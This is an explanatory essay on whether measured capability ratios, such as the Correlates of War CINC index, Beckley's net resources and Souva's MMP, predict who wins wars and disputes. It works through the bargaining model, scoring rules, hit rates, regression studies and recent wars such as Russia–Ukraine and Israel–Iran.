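# Do measured capability ratios predict the outcomes of crises and wars?

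## What a capability ratio is and what it should predict

A capability ratio measures how strong one state is relative to another. Political scientists calculate it by dividing one state's measured capabilities by the two states' total, so it runs from 0 to 1. A ratio of 0.5 means the two states are equal, and 0.9 means the first state has 90% of their combined capabilities. The capabilities are things that governments have long counted, such as soldiers, military budgets, steel production and population. Researchers use the ratio in statistical studies to test whether the stronger side wins wars, prevails in disputes, gains concessions through threats, or starts more conflicts.

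The evidence is mixed on whether the stronger side does better, though most people would expect it to on at least the first three counts. Some measures of strength predict the winners of wars fairly well, but *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel 2019) found the standard capability ratio barely better than random guessing at predicting how militarized disputes end. Today, a state with a lead in artificial intelligence might hope to turn that lead into bargaining leverage, and the record of older advantages bears on whether it could.

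*The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, discusses Robert Dahl's 1957 definition of power, under which A has power over B if A can get B to do what B otherwise would not. To observe power in that sense, a researcher would have to know what B would have done if A had left it alone, which is almost impossible between countries. So researchers count resources as a proxy for power.

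### Building the index

The usual measure of national capability is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) from the Correlates of War Project, an academic effort to collect data on states and their conflicts. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey introduced the index in 1972, with data for only the major powers. The current release, *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, gives a score for every state in every year from 1816 to 2022.

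CINC rests on six indicators, two for each of three dimensions. Military expenditure and military personnel stand for armed strength, iron and steel production and primary energy consumption for industry, and total and urban population for demography. For each year the compilers add up an indicator across all states, divide each state's figure by that world total, and so obtain six shares. The score is their plain average:

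CINC = (spending share + personnel share + energy share + steel share + urban population share + total population share) / 6

Take two invented states whose shares of the world total, in percent, are as follows.

| Indicator | State A | State B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military spending | 40 | 15 |
| Military personnel | 15 | 20 |
| Energy consumption | 20 | 20 |
| Iron and steel | 10 | 45 |
| Urban population | 8 | 25 |
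| Total population | 5 | 20 |
| CINC | 0.163 | 0.242 |

A's capability ratio is A/(A+B), or 0.163 / (0.163 + 0.242) = 0.40. By this measure A is the weaker party, although it spends more than twice as much as B on its armed forces.

The example mixes two kinds of strength because CINC averages all six indicators. Latent power is the resources, such as wealth and population, that a state could turn into military force, and actual power is the force it already has. Only two of the indicators, military spending and military personnel, reflect actual power. A's ratio would be 0.61 on those two alone and 0.28 on the other four. The 0.61 looks like the better guide to a war that ends in six weeks, and the 0.28 is perhaps the better guide to one that lasts five years.

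Studies also vary in how they combine the two scores. Some take the logarithm of A's score over B's, which for these states is about −0.39. Others measure how lopsided the pair is by the stronger side's share (0.60 here), whichever state that is. This share doesn't identify the stronger state, so it can be used to study whether a pair fights but not to predict who wins. Most pairs are very lopsided. Across some 21,000 pairs of states since 1816, the stronger state held on average about 86 percent of the pair's total, an advantage of roughly six to one.

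### Faults in the measure

The equal weights are a convention. If military spending gets half the weight in the example and the other five indicators get a tenth each, A's ratio rises from 0.40 to 0.56. A then counts as the stronger state, even though the data are the same.

Even with the weights fixed, the ratio depends on countries outside the pair. Each indicator enters as a share of the world total, so when the rest of the world makes more steel, steel counts for less in the comparison between A and B. Suppose other countries increase their steel production until world output doubles. A's steel share falls to 5 percent and B's to 22.5 percent, and A's ratio rises from 0.40 to 0.43, though neither state has changed.

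Population strongly affects the index. Two of the six indicators count people directly, and the number of soldiers tends to rise with population. In 1860, its first year in the data, China scored 0.174, more than a sixth of the world's measured capabilities. British and French troops occupied Beijing that same year. Several rival measures are designed to correct for population's influence. Michael Beckley's net resources measure multiplies GDP by GDP per capita, Mark Souva's material military power (MMP) counts a state's share of the world's major weapons, and surplus domestic product subtracts what a population needs for bare subsistence from GDP.

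Only 39 percent of the 14,129 state-years (one state in one year) between 1816 and 2001 have a nonzero value for every component of the index. Military expenditure is missing in 14 percent of all state-years, partly because governments hide it and partly because wars destroy the records. Iron and steel production is zero in 56 percent. Most of those zeros seem to be accurate, since many poor states made no steel, but they leave little basis for comparing two small states.

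Missing values also distort the ratio, in a way that is harder to see. According to the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), the compilers average over whichever components they have, and a missing figure adds nothing to the world total. If B's steel figure were missing from the example, B's average would cover five indicators and drop to 0.20. The world total for steel would also shrink, raising A's share of it from 10 to about 18 percent. A's ratio would rise from 0.40 to 0.47 even though neither state's actual capabilities had changed.

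One wrong entry can substantially change a country's score. An earlier release of the data gave Russia 15.2 million military personnel for 2000, when the right figure was about one million. Correcting that typing error cut Russia's CINC from 0.11 to 0.05. Most entries are more accurate than that, but many are estimates. Only 21 percent of the urban population figures up to 2001 have an identifiable source, compared with 95 percent for energy.

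The compilers' omissions matter at least as much. They excluded location and terrain because these describe a relation between two states rather than an attribute of either one. They excluded political institutions, the regime's legitimacy and the competence of its security officials because these determine how efficiently a state uses its resources. Both decisions make sense for an index of resources, but they are a problem for anyone trying to predict who would win. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that research on dispute onset has generally overlooked distance, although a state's strength declines as it is projected further from home. *Deficiency of Disparity* says that when broad measures fail on particular wars, they miss power projection, doctrine, geography and readiness. In a RAND study of national power, Tellis (2000) recalled that some aggregate indicators had classed both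 the Soviet Union and Iraq as significant powers shortly before the Soviet Union collapsed from within and Iraq proved ineffectual in war.

The Correlates of War Project states in its codebook that it wanted its index to capture what scholars agreed were the main components of general capability, not to be "the most comprehensive predictor of success in diplomacy, crisis, or war". It left the link between capability and success as an empirical question, adding that evidence was mounting that the two differ in important ways. Later researchers used the index to study exactly that kind of success, largely because no other measure covered every state for two centuries.

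Scholars disagree about how much the choice of measure matters. *The Balance of Power and War* holds that the available measures correlate strongly, so swapping one for another is unlikely to change much. But Carroll and Kenkel applied machine learning to the same data that underlie the capability ratio, and the resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) scores predicted dispute outcomes about ten times better than the ratio did. Two measures can correlate strongly across all pairs of states and still differ in the cases that end in a confrontation.

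### What power should do in a bargain

What should a perfect measure of relative strength predict? Most work in this field starts from the bargaining model of war, which Fearon (1995) put into its standard form in *Rationalist explanations for war*.

Two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as territory, with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting causes losses of cA to A and cB to B, in the same units as the prize. If both care only about their average return, war is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A peaceful settlement gives A the share x and B the rest. A prefers it to war if x is greater than p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, that is, if x is less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement with x between p − cA and p + cB to fighting. This interval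 is called the bargaining range, and it is never empty because war causes losses to both sides.

With p = 0.7 and costs of 0.1 each, the range runs from 0.6 to 0.8. If p rises to 0.9, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.0. It has moved in A's favor, but its width is still 0.2, the sum of the two costs. So the model predicts better terms for the stronger side. It does not by itself predict more or fewer wars, because at either value of p there are settlements that both sides would prefer to war.

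The settlement a state will accept depends as much on its cost of fighting as on its strength. The model measures cost relative to the value of the prize, so a state that cares a great deal about the issue has a lower cost for the same number of dead. Political scientists use the word "resolve" for how much cost and risk a side will bear over the issue in dispute. Suppose A has a 0.9 chance of winning but a cost of 0.4, as a great power might in a quarrel far from home. It will settle for anything above 0.5 of the prize. With a 0.7 chance and a cost of 0.1, it would hold out for 0.6. A accepts less when it is militarily stronger because its cost is also higher, and a capability ratio doesn't measure that cost.

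What each side already holds also matters. Suppose A holds 0.65 of the territory. At p = 0.7, war would bring A only 0.6, so its threat to fight for more is not credible. At p = 0.9, war would bring A 0.8, so the threat is credible and B should give up at least another 0.15. But if A already held 0.85, it would gain nothing from war at p = 0.9. Strength yields concessions when war would bring a state more than it already holds. A study that measures strength but omits the status quo will find that strong states sometimes gain and sometimes don't, with no obvious pattern.

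If a deal is always available, wars need further explanation. The main one Fearon proposes is private information combined with a motive to bluff. Suppose that A knows its chance of winning is 0.7, while B estimates it at 0.45. A will accept nothing below 0.6, and B will offer nothing above 0.55. Bargaining fails whenever A's estimate exceeds B's by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, here 0.2. A could try to correct B's estimate, but a weaker A would make the same claims, so B has reason to discount them.

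Fearon's other candidate explanation is a commitment problem, which arises when power is shifting. If B expects p to rise from 0.7 to 0.9, it can fight now for an expected 0.2, or wait for a settlement that will leave it between 0 and 0.2. A would like to promise restraint, but nothing binds it to keep the promise. Unless A can compensate B in advance, B may choose to fight. The expected change in p drives this kind of war, and a single year's capability ratio does not measure that change.

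*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that states can take anything both sides see before a war into account in a settlement that avoids it. Gartzke compares this to a poker game in which each player keeps the same cards in every round. Once the players learn who has what, the sure losers stop betting and the strong hands win very little. Published figures on steel and soldiers are likewise visible to both sides. Gartzke therefore expected researchers to predict reasonably well which states might come to a crisis, but to do little better than chance at predicting which crises would become wars. His argument assumes that states read the visible evidence correctly and act on it, which they do not always do. It still gives a reason to expect weak results from a capability ratio, even if the ratio were a good measure.

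### From the ratio to a probability

The model runs on p, and nobody observes p. To test the model with CINC, a researcher has to assume some rule that turns two capability scores into a chance of winning. Economists call such a rule a contest success function. A common version sets

p = A^s / (A^s + B^s)

where A and B are the two sides' capabilities and s expresses how decisive an advantage is. If s = 1, p equals the capability ratio, and state A in the example has a 0.40 chance of beating B. If s = 3, advantages compound and A's chance is about 0.24. As s approaches zero, every war becomes a coin toss whatever the armies look like. Another family of rules works from the difference between the two sides' capabilities instead of their ratio.

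Reading the capability ratio as a probability of victory therefore assumes that s is 1, that CINC measures the right resources, that both sides bring all of them to the fight, and that no allies join. Most regression studies relax the first assumption, since they estimate from the data how steeply outcomes change with the ratio. They keep the other three or handle them with control variables. When a study finds that the ratio predicts badly, the theory, the index, or the assumptions linking them may be wrong, and we can't tell which from the result alone.

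### The outcomes that studies try to predict

Four outcomes recur in this literature, and the bargaining model has something different to offer on each.

Victory in war is the outcome closest to p. The Correlates of War Project counts a conflict between states as a war once it has killed about a thousand combatants, and researchers then code which side won.

Dispute outcomes cover far more cases. Under the standard definition, quoted in *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025), a militarized interstate dispute (MID) consists of one or more incidents in which a state, on its government's orders, openly and deliberately threatens another with force, makes a show of force or uses it. Both a naval standoff and a world war qualify. One side may prevail, or the dispute may end in stalemate, an outcome that p does not describe.

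A compellent threat is a threat of force meant to make the target change what it is doing or give something up. If the threat works, the state that made it gets a concession. The model predicts that the stronger side's advantage is greatest in winning concessions, though this depends on what each side already holds.

Onset means the start of a dispute or war. Researchers study dyads, or pairs of states, and check whether a conflict began between each pair in each year. A directed dyad separates A acting on B from B acting on A, so the data can show which state moved first. The model makes no prediction about onset from the level of p alone.

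The first three outcomes share a problem. Researchers see wars, disputes and threats only where states chose to enter them, and states base that choice partly on relative strength. Such distortions are called selection effects.

### Scoring a prediction

The natural benchmark for a ratio's predictions is the base rate, which is how common the outcome is in the data. New disputes are rare. *An Integrated Human-Computer System for Controlling Interstate Disputes* (2007) used 27,737 dyad-years from 1946 to 1992, all from pairs of states with some realistic chance of conflict. A new dispute began in 892 of them, or 3.2 percent. A forecaster who always answered "no dispute" would miss every dispute and still be right in almost 97 percent of cases.

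Accuracy is therefore a poor score, and many studies use log loss instead. The forecaster gives a probability to each possible outcome, and the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The penalty is 0.22 if that probability was 0.8 and 1.61 if it was 0.2, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A model's log loss is its average penalty over all cases.

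Imagine ten disputes, of which A's side won six and B's side four. A baseline that knows only the base rate gives A a 0.6 chance every time, and its log loss is 0.673. A model that gives 0.8 to the true winner in eight disputes, and 0.2 in the other two, has a log loss of 0.500. The proportional reduction in loss is the share of the baseline's error that the model removes:

(0.673 − 0.500) / 0.673 = 0.26

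So the model cuts the log loss by 26 percent. An overconfident model that picks the same eight winners but gives every pick a probability of 0.99 has a log loss of 0.93, a proportional reduction of minus 38 percent. It is right just as often, but its probabilities are worse forecasts than the base rate.

Researchers can always lower a model's loss on the cases used to fit it by adding variables until the model has in effect memorized those cases. They commonly guard against this in two ways. Out-of-sample prediction tests the model on cases that were not used to fit it. The Akaike Information Criterion (AIC) uses the original cases but adds a penalty for complexity. It equals twice the number of fitted parameters plus twice the total log loss, and lower is better. Suppose the model above has three parameters and the baseline has one. On ten disputes, the model scores 16.0 and the baseline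 15.5, so the gain in fit does not outweigh the penalty for the extra parameters. On a hundred disputes with the same average losses, the model scores 106 and the baseline 137, so the model is clearly better. AIC values are meaningful only when compared with others from the same data.

These scores can differ greatly from statistical significance, the older standard in this literature. *The Balance of Power and War* reports a regression on pairs of states from 1816 to 2014 in which the logged power ratio had a coefficient of 0.084 on a state's starting a confrontation. That is ten times its standard error, so an association almost certainly exists in the data. Yet the coefficient implies that a tenfold advantage in capabilities raises the odds of starting a confrontation by about a fifth, and because those odds are very small to begin with, they remain very small.

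## How often the stronger side wins wars

The simplest test of a power measure is to list past wars, mark the side that ranked higher on the measure when each war began, and count how often that side won. The share of wars it won is the hit rate. Random guessing would have a hit rate of about 50 percent. The better measures have hit rates of roughly 70 to 80 percent, but these come from short lists of wars and depend a good deal on which wars the researcher leaves off.

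A hit rate uses only the ranking of the two sides. A capability ratio of 0.51 and one of 0.95 both count as a forecast that the first side will win, so a hit rate can't show whether a bigger lead makes victory more likely.

### The early tallies

*War So Terrible* (Knuth 2012), a master's thesis on war outcomes, lists four works from 1972 to 1990 finding that the larger side normally wins. Other researchers of the period held that the side that started the war normally won. Both can be true, because the states that start wars are usually the stronger ones.

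The oldest of the four is Rosen's *War power and the willingness to suffer* (1972). Rosen's power ratio combines strength with cost tolerance, meaning how much loss a side will take before it gives up:

(cost tolerance of A / strength of B) / (cost tolerance of B / strength of A)

The first bracket is roughly how long A can last, since a stronger B inflicts losses faster. The second is how long B can last. The formula can be rearranged as A's strength times A's tolerance for losses, divided by B's strength times B's tolerance. If A is three times as strong but B will bear four times the losses, the ratio is 3/4 and B should win. In this formula, a weaker side can make up for its lack of strength by tolerating proportionally greater losses.

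Researchers can look up a state's strength but not its cost tolerance, at least before the war. Inferring cost tolerance from how long the state kept fighting uses the outcome to predict the outcome. Perhaps for that reason, later scholars have drawn opposite lessons from Rosen's chapter, which can't both be right about the same measure of strength. Knuth cites it for the finding that the larger side normally wins, while others cite it to support the claim that the materially weaker side has won about half of modern wars.

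Frank Wayman, J. David Singer and Gary Goertz studied the same question in *Capabilities, Allocations, and Success in Militarized Disputes and Wars* (1983). As the title suggests, they looked at both a state's total capabilities and the share it allocates to its armed forces. This is close to the distinction between latent and actual power.

In *The War Ledger* (1980), A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler used taxation to gauge how much of a country's output its government can obtain. Their index of political capacity divides the taxes a government collects by the amount that would be normal for an economy of its type. They multiply national output by this index, then add foreign aid, weighted by the recipient's capacity to tax.

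Suppose A has an output of 100 and B has 150, and governments of comparable countries collect 20 percent of output in taxes. A collects 30 percent, so its index is 1.5 and its weighted output is 150. B collects 15 percent, so its index is 0.75 and its weighted output is 112.5. A's ratio rises from 0.40 on output alone to 0.57 with the weighting. Cases like North Vietnam, which won despite being far poorer than South Vietnam, make the idea attractive.

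Kugler later helped to correct the index. In *Assessing the Power of Nations* (Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues, 2021), he and his co-authors explain that it compares a government only with those of similar economies. It works for Britain and Germany but much less well for the United States and China. Their replacement starts from an estimate of the most each government could feasibly collect, given its mines, farms, exports, schooling and workforce. They score how close the government comes to that limit, combine the score with a measure of well-being based on life expectancy, and put the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

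Fisunoglu and colleagues then compared the measures on the great powers since 1980. China overtook the United States in 1995 by CINC and around 2015 by GDP adjusted for price differences. It came close to parity around 2019 by GDP weighted with the new index. They prefer the weighted version because its curves look most like what happened. That is a fair reason to distrust CINC, which also made the Soviet Union look much stronger than it was, but whether a measure looks plausible to experts is a weaker test than whether it predicts winners.

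The major wars in *The War Ledger* can illustrate a capability measure, but there are too few of them to show whether it predicts winners better than other measures. The archived dataset, ICPSR's *War Ledger Data, 1870-1974*, lists four in its file on major-power conflicts: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars.

By the mid-1990s, many in the field considered it settled that capabilities predict who wins wars. Knuth quotes a 1995 review by Richard Stoll, who found predicting the winner more promising than predicting a war's other features. Stoll added that researchers were using too many different measures of power and needed to find the best one. The two main attempts to find one since then are Beckley's and Souva's.

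### Net resources

Michael Beckley's *The Power of Nations* (2018) argues that GDP, military spending and CINC add up a country's resources without subtracting what it takes to run the country. Part of a country's output covers the inputs and damage of production, part feeds, treats and educates the population, and part pays for police and troops to keep order at home and guard the borders. A poor country with hundreds of millions of people can have a very large GDP but use nearly all of it in these ways, leaving little to send against an enemy.

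Nobody has accounts of these costs for every country over two centuries, so Beckley uses a shortcut. He multiplies GDP by GDP per capita, on the reasoning that a country with a high output per person has more left over. Since GDP per capita is GDP divided by population, the measure is

net resources = GDP² / population

Suppose country A has a GDP of 100 and 20 million people, while country B has a GDP of 200 and 100 million people. A's net resources are 500 and B's are 400, so A ranks higher even though its GDP is half of B's. In general, A ranks higher when the ratio of its GDP to B's, squared, is greater than the ratio of its population to B's.

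Beckley compares long rivalries in which one side had more people and larger total resources, while the other was richer per head. China had a larger economy than Britain when it lost the Opium Wars, and a larger one than Japan when it lost the war of 1894–95 in under nine months. Russia had far more people than Germany, yet Germany drove it out of the First World War while also fighting France and Britain. The last comparison, between the United States and the Soviet Union, is about which could keep up the competition, because they never fought each other directly.

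Rivalries like these are a sensible test, because only cases where gross and net measures disagree can show which predicts better. But Beckley knew the outcomes in advance, and rich countries differ from poor ones in more than their running costs. A high GDP per capita also goes along with better technology and administration and easier borrowing. In the First Opium War, for example, Britain had steam-powered warships and China had none. The comparisons therefore support the net measure more than the explanation behind it.

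The formula also goes badly wrong outside the great powers. On 2021 figures, Luxembourg, whose army has around a thousand soldiers, had about twelve times Ukraine's net resources and about half of Russia's. The formula may also underrate poor countries. Fisunoglu and colleagues object to surplus domestic product, which subtracts a subsistence income of $3 a day per person, because it assumes that poor societies can't mobilize their people effectively. They again point to North Vietnam, and their own index of political capacity has a correlation of only 0.43 with GDP per capita. Their objection also applies to Beckley's net resources, which rest on the same assumption. Beckley uses wealth per person to estimate what a state can spare for war, while Kugler's group uses taxation, so their measures would differ most for a poor country that collects taxes efficiently.

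Beckley reports that net resources predicted the outcomes of great powers' wars and disputes over two centuries more accurately than gross indicators did. A blogger, thirdwave, re-analysed Beckley's published data to compare the measures in wars in *The Power of Nations Code* (2021). For each pair of initiator and target, the blogger calculated the ratio between the two states on each measure, then fitted a straight line from the ratio to whether the initiator won. R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the line accounts for, was 0.07 for CINC, 0.12 for GDP and 0.26 for net resources.

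Net resources explained more than three times as much of the variation as CINC, but still left about three quarters of it unexplained. Some of the gain may come from the formula's squaring of GDP, which gives a state with twice the output of an equally populous enemy a ratio of 0.80 instead of 0.67. If real advantages compound in war, the steeper ratio will fit better regardless of what it measures. The three regressions may also use slightly different sets of pairs, since the code drops a pair only when the figure needed for that regression is missing.

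By the blogger's count, net resources correctly predicted the winner in 107 of 141 pairs (76 percent). Always picking the initiator, which requires no economic data, would have been right in 99 pairs (70 percent), eight fewer.

That comparison understates how much strength mattered. Initiators with greater net resources than their targets won 82 of 99 pairs (83 percent), while those with fewer won 17 of 42 (40 percent). The overall hit rate barely reflects this large difference because most initiators were the stronger side.

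### Counting weapons

Net resources estimate military strength from the economy. Souva (2023) argues in *Material military power* that weapons are central to military power and that the usual measures account for them only indirectly. His measure, MMP, covers every country for each year from 1865 to 2019. It reflects each country's share of the world's major naval, air and land weapons, nuclear weapons and ballistic missile capability.

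MMP therefore measures existing military force. A populous country with few tanks scores low, even if its factories could make more next year. A small country that has bought a modern air force scores high, whether or not its pilots have learned to use it.

Souva tested MMP on 36 bilateral wars between 1865 and 2007. It identified the winner about 80 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for military spending and 69 percent for Beckley's net resources. Those percentages correspond to the following numbers of wars, shown with the range of plausible true hit rates for each.

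| Measure | Correct calls | Hit rate | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMP | 29 of 36 | 81% | 65–90% |
| Military spending | 27 of 36 | 75% | 59–86% |
| Net resources | 25 of 36 | 69% | 53–82% |

All three do better than guessing. Someone tossing a coin for each war would get 25 or more right only about 1.4 percent of the time. The evidence for ranking the three is much weaker, because their intervals overlap almost entirely.

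All three measures were tested on the same wars, so a more sensitive comparison of any two uses only the wars where their predictions differ. MMP predicted the outcomes of four more wars correctly than net resources did. Suppose their predictions differed in exactly four wars and MMP was right in all four. If neither measure were better, each would have an even chance of being right in each of those wars, and the probability that the same measure would be right in all four is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. This is the p-value of an exact sign test, and it is above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

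MMP's four-war lead is strongest as evidence if the two measures disagreed on only four wars and MMP was right in all of them. If they disagreed on eight, with MMP right in six and net resources in two, the lead would be the same but the p-value would be 0.29. Six disagreements, all in MMP's favor, would lower the p-value to 0.03. If the measures disagree on four of every 36 bilateral wars, it would take 54 such wars to produce six disagreements.

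The gap between MMP and military spending is two wars, and the same test gives at best 0.5. If both governments publish honest defense budgets, comparing those budgets predicts the winner of a bilateral war nearly as well as a worldwide weapons inventory does.

The choice of wars probably also improves MMP's results. A list of bilateral wars excludes both world wars, in which states had years to turn industry and population into armies. In a war that ends within months, the weapons each side already has should matter more than what it could build. Governments that expect to fight also buy weapons first, so a high score may partly reflect preparation for that particular war. This doesn't make the forecast worse, but the same stock of weapons might predict less well for a state that bought them with no war in mind.

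### How the list of wars changes the answer

Net resources had a hit rate of 76 percent on the blogger's 141 pairs and 69 percent on Souva's 36 wars. This difference of almost seven points for the same measure is larger than the gap between MMP and military spending. Each of the 36 wars accounts for 2.8 points, so a researcher can erase one measure's lead over another by recoding two wars, without changing any data on power.

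The first choice is how to handle wars with more than two participants. Souva's test excludes them, which keeps the comparison simple but loses the two world wars, Korea and the 1991 Gulf War. thirdwave's code excludes states that joined a war later and compares each initiator with a target, so a large war can produce several entries. Germany's defeat of Poland in 1939 can count as a win for the stronger side, although Germany lost the wider war that followed. Entries from one large war also share causes, so 141 pairs provide less information than 141 separate wars would.

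The other option is to add up each coalition's capabilities. This helps explain the outcome in 1945, when the combined resources of the United States, the Soviet Union and the British Empire were far greater than Germany's and Japan's. But the analyst has to decide when to add each country. If the total includes the United States from 1939, the ratio uses information that Hitler could not have had at the time. Adding it only in December 1941 changes the forecast in the middle of the war.

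Draws are the second problem. thirdwave kept only pairs in which one side won, and hit rates usually come from such lists because a forecast of the winner can't be checked against a war that nobody won. If nine draws were added to Souva's 36 wars, MMP's hit rate would fall from 81 to 64 percent if each draw counted as a miss, or to 74 percent if each counted as half a hit. Neither rule is obviously right, because a government that attacks a weaker neighbor and ends up where it began hasn't lost, but it has failed to get what we would expect from its strength.

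Virginia Page Fortna, in *Where Have All the Victories Gone?* (2009), found that clear victories in wars between states became rarer after 1945. Dropping draws from a tally therefore removes a larger share of recent wars than of older ones. It would exclude the Iran–Iraq War, for example, in which Iran had about three times Iraq's population, but the border in 1988, after eight years of fighting, was essentially where it had been in 1980.

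Lindley and Schildkraut found a related decline in a database of decisions to go to war. States that started wars won more than 70 percent of the time before 1900, but only about a third of the time since 1945. If initiators are still mostly the stronger side, as they were in the 141 pairs, then the stronger side has become much less likely to win, and a hit rate averaged over two centuries overstates how often it wins today. Some of the decline may be due to stalemates replacing victories, and some to changes in who attacks whom.

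### Wars after the datasets end

Souva's test ends in 2007. Later wars are a useful check, because nobody could have adjusted these measures to fit them. CINC and MMP don't cover the most recent conflicts, so the approximate ratios below use World Bank figures for population and GDP and Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates of military spending.

| First side against second, year of data | Population | Military spending | Net resources |
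| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Azerbaijan against Armenia, 2019 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Russia against Ukraine, 2021 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Israel against Iran, 2024 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Azerbaijan attacked in September 2020 to recover Nagorno-Karabakh and the surrounding districts, which Armenian forces had held since the early 1990s. It won in 44 days. Armenia gave up the districts and part of Karabakh itself, and Azerbaijan took the rest in a one-day offensive in 2023. Every ratio in the table favored Azerbaijan, so all of them predicted the winner correctly. But Azerbaijan also had about twice Armenia's population in the first war over the territory, which it lost in 1994. Oil revenue paid for a much better army between the two wars. A population ratio would have given nearly the same forecast both times, while a count of weapons might have reflected the change.

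Russia's lead over Ukraine was wider than Azerbaijan's over Armenia on both spending and net resources. In February 2022, American officials warned that Kyiv could fall within days. Russian troops withdrew from around Kyiv about five weeks after the invasion began, and that autumn they lost most of the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson. By late 2025, Russia held roughly a fifth of Ukraine after nearly four years of fighting and very heavy losses.

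In this war, a ratio above 0.9 failed badly as a prediction of a quick victory but did well as a prediction of which side would hold more of the other's territory. A dataset that accepts only wins and losses would have to exclude the war for as long as it lasted, and permanently if it ended in a draw.

The prewar ratio also became outdated fairly quickly. SIPRI put Russia's military spending in 2023 at $109 billion and Ukraine's at about $65 billion, a ratio of 0.63. Ukraine also received at least $35 billion in military aid that year, which brought the ratio down to 0.52, close to parity. No foreign army had officially joined the war on Ukraine's side, so a coder would still have listed it as a bilateral war and compared Russia with Ukraine alone. Organski and Kugler's formula fits the war better because it includes foreign aid.

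The measures differ more sharply on the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran than on the other two wars. Iran is ahead on five of CINC's six indicators, all except military spending, so a CINC ratio would rank Israel as clearly the weaker side. Net resources and military spending both rank Israel as much the stronger. Over twelve days, Israel gained control of the air over much of Iran, and the United States joined in to bomb three nuclear sites. About a thousand people died in Iran and around thirty in Israel. The military result matched the rankings by net resources and military spending, not the ranking by CINC.

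It is less clear that the war counts as a victory. The two countries share no border, so neither army could occupy the other's territory, and Iran could not use most of its population and steel in the fighting. The ceasefire left Iran's government in place and the future of its uranium enrichment unresolved. The war may also have killed fewer than the thousand combatants that the usual definition of a war requires.

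India and Pakistan had fought for four days the month before. India's economy was about ten times as large as Pakistan's and its military budget about eight times, so India's share of the two countries' total was near 0.9 on both measures. Each government claimed success, and neither gained any territory. The fighting killed far fewer than a thousand people, so it won't appear in a tally of wars.

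## Why stronger sides lose: regressions on wars and battles

The stronger side in a war often has other advantages. It may have attacked first, brought allies, or fought on open ground that suited its tanks. Counting how often the stronger side won attributes the effects of all these advantages to strength. A regression estimates how much the chance of winning changes with relative capability among wars that are alike in the other respects. Comparing stronger and weaker initiators in thirdwave's data did this crudely for one factor, since all of those states had attacked first. A regression can account for many factors at once, but the researcher has to assume a formula for how they combine.

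Several of the studies below use a formula called probit. It gives each state in a war a score by multiplying each of its characteristics, such as capabilities and terrain, by a coefficient and adding the results. The state's probability of winning is the share of the area under a bell curve that lies below its score. A score of 0 means 50 percent, 1 means 84 percent and 2 means 98 percent, so the same extra advantage raises the probability more in an even war than in a lopsided one. A computer picks the coefficients that make the actual outcomes as probable as possible.

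### Strategy, terrain and democracy

Stam, in *Win, Lose, or Draw* (1996), used wars from the early 1800s to the late 1980s to compare the resources leaders had with the choices they made during the war. The main choice is strategy, which can be to disrupt the enemy by rapid maneuver, wear it down by attrition, or punish it until it gives up. The effect of terrain depends partly on strategy, since mountains and jungle hinder a tank offensive far more than a guerrilla campaign. Stam argues that domestic politics often pushes governments into a strategy that isn't the best available, which is one reason a state with more resources might lose.

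In *Democracies at War* (2002), Reiter and Stam found that democracies are more likely to win their wars, even after controlling for capability, terrain and strategy. They argue that elected leaders expect voters to punish a defeat, so they start only wars they think they can win, and that democratic soldiers fight with more initiative and under better leaders. They attribute little of this advantage to economic strength or to alliances among democracies.

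This started a long argument about democracy, which matters here mainly because the same regressions also estimate the effect of capability. Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, re-ran Reiter and Stam's model on their data. Each of the 197 observations is one state in one war, coded as a win or a loss, with draws left out. The table applies his coefficients to a state that starts with a 50 percent chance of winning. Capability is a share of the total, from 0 to 1, and democracy is a score from −10 to 10.

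| Change, with everything else held fixed | Added to the score | New chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own share of capabilities rises by 0.1 | 0.37 | 65% |
| Own share of capabilities rises by 0.3 | 1.12 | 87% |
| Allies' share of capabilities rises by 0.1 | 0.47 | 68% |
| Democracy score of an initiator rises by 10 | 0.68 | 75% |
| Military quality ratio rises from 1 to 2 | 0.05 | 52% |

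Capability still has a large effect in this model after the controls. Allied capability seems to have at least as large an effect as a state's own.

The quality ratio compares the two sides' spending per soldier and is the model's closest measure of technology. Its effect is small and might be zero (the coefficient is 0.052, with a standard error of 0.033). This is weak evidence against a technological edge, because spending per soldier also reflects wages, pensions and the price of food, so two armies can spend the same amount per soldier and have very different weapons.

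Desch calculated how much a one-unit change in each variable affects the chance of winning. He got 1.48 for capabilities and 0.027 for an initiator's democracy score, and concluded that democracy has one of the smallest effects in the model. But the units aren't comparable. One unit of capability is the full range from having nothing to having everything, while one unit of democracy is a single step on a 21-point scale. Raising a state's share of capabilities by 0.1 has about the same effect as raising its democracy score by five or six points, and enemies often differ by more than that on both measures. The regression is therefore better evidence that capability matters a great deal than that democracy hardly matters.

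Terrain's coefficient, −10.9, is the largest in the model, but it is similarly hard to interpret on its own because the model also includes terrain multiplied by strategy, with a coefficient of 3.6. Bad terrain can therefore be a severe handicap under one strategy and a minor one under another.

Desch's pseudo-R² is the proportional reduction in log loss. Compared with the base rate, a model with only the democracy score cuts log loss by 2.5 percent, and the full model cuts it by 52 percent. The full model's AIC is about 156, against 270 for democracy alone, so the improvement in fit is far bigger than the penalty for eleven more parameters. But these figures come from the wars used to fit the model, and the 197 observations contain less information than 197 independent ones would, because one side's win is the other side's loss.

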